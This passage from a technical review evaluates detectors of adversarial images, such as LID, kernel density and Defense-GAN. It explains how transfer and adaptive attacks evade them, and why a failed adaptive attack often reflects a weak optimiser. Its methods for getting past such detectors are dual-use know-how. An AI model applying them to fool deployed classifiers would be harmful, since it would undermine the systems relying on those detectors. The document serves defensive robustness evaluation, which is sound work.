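| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 9.1% | 16.1% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 15.6% | 17.7% | 38% |

The 1% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 is weak evidence against the detector, because about 96% of those images still got the right label. The attack had failed on them, and a detector does little harm by letting a correctly classified image through. The 0% in the last column is also weak evidence, because it comes from a few dozen images at most. Even at κ = 40, fewer than one in six of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the target.

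The MNIST result at κ = 40 is much more informative because nearly all of those attacks worked. The detector flagged 36% of the images, compared with 49% when the tester made them directly on the target network. About 61% of the images both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. The attacker needed no access to the target network, even though the detector had trained on the same attack with the same κ.

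EAD images transferred better than Opt images. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, about 30% of the EAD images fooled the target, roughly twice the share for Opt. The detector flagged 22% to 23% of all the EAD images.

*Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) describes a defence that adds a second output to the classifier, and its detection performance held steady as κ rose from 0 to 40. The test used 1,000 adversarial images from a substitute network and 1,000 natural images at each κ. On CIFAR-10, the defence caught more than 95% of the adversarial images with a precision above 75%. At 75% precision, it would also have flagged about a third of the natural images, which would be too many for most uses.

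### An attack that takes LID into account

Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors in the 2017 survey by Carlini and Wagner. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Ma and colleagues used the same general approach to test LID. They added a term to Opt's objective that penalises a high LID, so the attack had to find an image that was close to the original, had the wrong label and had a low LID. They calculated this term at the logit layer, searched for its best weight over nine orders of magnitude, and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset.

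Their standard detector uses LID at every layer, but the attack's extra term directly lowers it at only one. An attack can fail against that detector just because its objective leaves out most of the layers the detector measures.

Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a detector that uses LID at the logit layer alone. They considered this a fairer comparison, because Opt uses only the logits to guide its changes. The table shows how often the attack failed to find a valid adversarial example.

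| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID at all layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LID at the logit layer only | 100% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

They concluded that adding LID to the attack's objective does not make detection harder for their method. They contrasted this with kernel density, which Carlini and Wagner had evaded on MNIST by adding it to the objective. This result would be impressive if the attack's failures reflected a real property of adversarial examples, since even the simplified detector stopped at least 95% of attacks by someone who knew how it worked.

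### How to read a failed adaptive attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the optimiser. LID depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. The gradient gives a direction that lowers the LID for the current neighbours, but that direction may be wrong once the neighbours change.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the reference points are at −4, −2.2, 2 and 4.2, the input is at 0, and the detector uses three neighbours. The nearest three are at 2, −2.2 and −4. If those neighbours stayed the same, moving the input to the right would lower its estimated LID, so an optimiser would take that step.

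| Position of the input | Distances to three neighbours | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2.2, 4 | 2.32 |
| 0.5, with the old neighbours | 1.5, 2.7, 4.5 | 1.86 |
| 0.5, with the actual neighbours | 1.5, 2.7, 3.7 | 2.46 |

At 0.5, the point at 4.2 is closer than the one at −4 and replaces it as a neighbour, so the LID rises instead of falling. A real detector uses 20 neighbours in a layer with many dimensions, which gives the optimiser many more chances to make this kind of error.

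Opt has no distance limit, so it could in principle turn any image into an ordinary photograph of the target class. The classifier would normally give that photograph the target label, and the LID detector passes about 98% of natural images. A solution therefore exists for practically every image, however good the detector is, so a 100% failure rate also points to a failure of the optimiser.

This argument does not show that any of those solutions is close to the original, which is what matters for security. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) makes a corresponding objection about successful attacks. An earlier adaptive attack had defeated one version of the feature-squeezing defence, but the paper considers its success rate a poor measure of robustness because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. The paper instead measures success under different limits on the size of the change. If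 an attack fails even with unlimited changes, there is a problem in the search. Since success under those conditions reveals little about the defence, the useful figure is the distance from the original at which attacks begin to work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list other signs that a gradient is misleading the attack:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network works better than one with full access.
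- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising the distance limit does not raise the success rate.

In each case an attack with fewer advantages does at least as well as one with more, and something similar seems to have happened with LID. In Lu, Chen and Yu's oblivious test at κ = 0, 11% of Opt images on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST evaded a detector that used all the layers. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack on such a detector never succeeded on either dataset, though a working adaptive attack should do at least as well as an oblivious one. The two tests used different thresholds and perhaps chose target classes differently, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the 41-point gap on MNIST.

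The dropout detector in the 2017 survey is a useful precedent because it looked far stronger under the first attack than it was. Carlini and Wagner began with the kind of objective that had worked on other detectors, and the dropout detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the problem to the uncertainty score, which used probabilities instead of logits and so left no suitable value of c. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The defence still had some effect, raising the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10.

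A better attack does not always defeat a defence completely. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, then classifies the replacement. In its designers' tests, with no limit on distortion, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable version 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suspected that the replacement step was breaking the gradients. Their attack worked around that step and reduced accuracy to 55%, which showed that the original tests had overstated the defence. Seven of the nine defences in their study relied on unusable or misleading gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially.

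They did not try to repair the adaptive objective for LID, since high-confidence images already got past the detector without one. This result is enough to reject LID as a defence against those images, but it does not establish how far a well-designed adaptive L2 attack would have to move an image to evade the detector.

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 fooled a kernel density detector but not a separate check on the classifier's confidence. With κ = 5, none of the images met the density condition on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the attack has difficulty fooling both checks at once, which may be true of this attack. But natural images of the target class can satisfy both conditions, so a 100% failure rate again suggests that the search was weak. A stronger test would try other objectives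 and report the distance at which they succeed.

The same caution applies to new detectors that use LID. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that *GeoDetect* remains reliable under adaptive attacks. Two of its four scores, LID and the average distance to the nearest neighbours, depend on a set of neighbours that can change during the search. Mahalanobis distance uses a fixed centre and spread, so it changes smoothly as the attack alters the image. A failed adaptive attack on it would be better evidence of robustness than a failed attack on LID, because changing neighbours could not have caused the failure.
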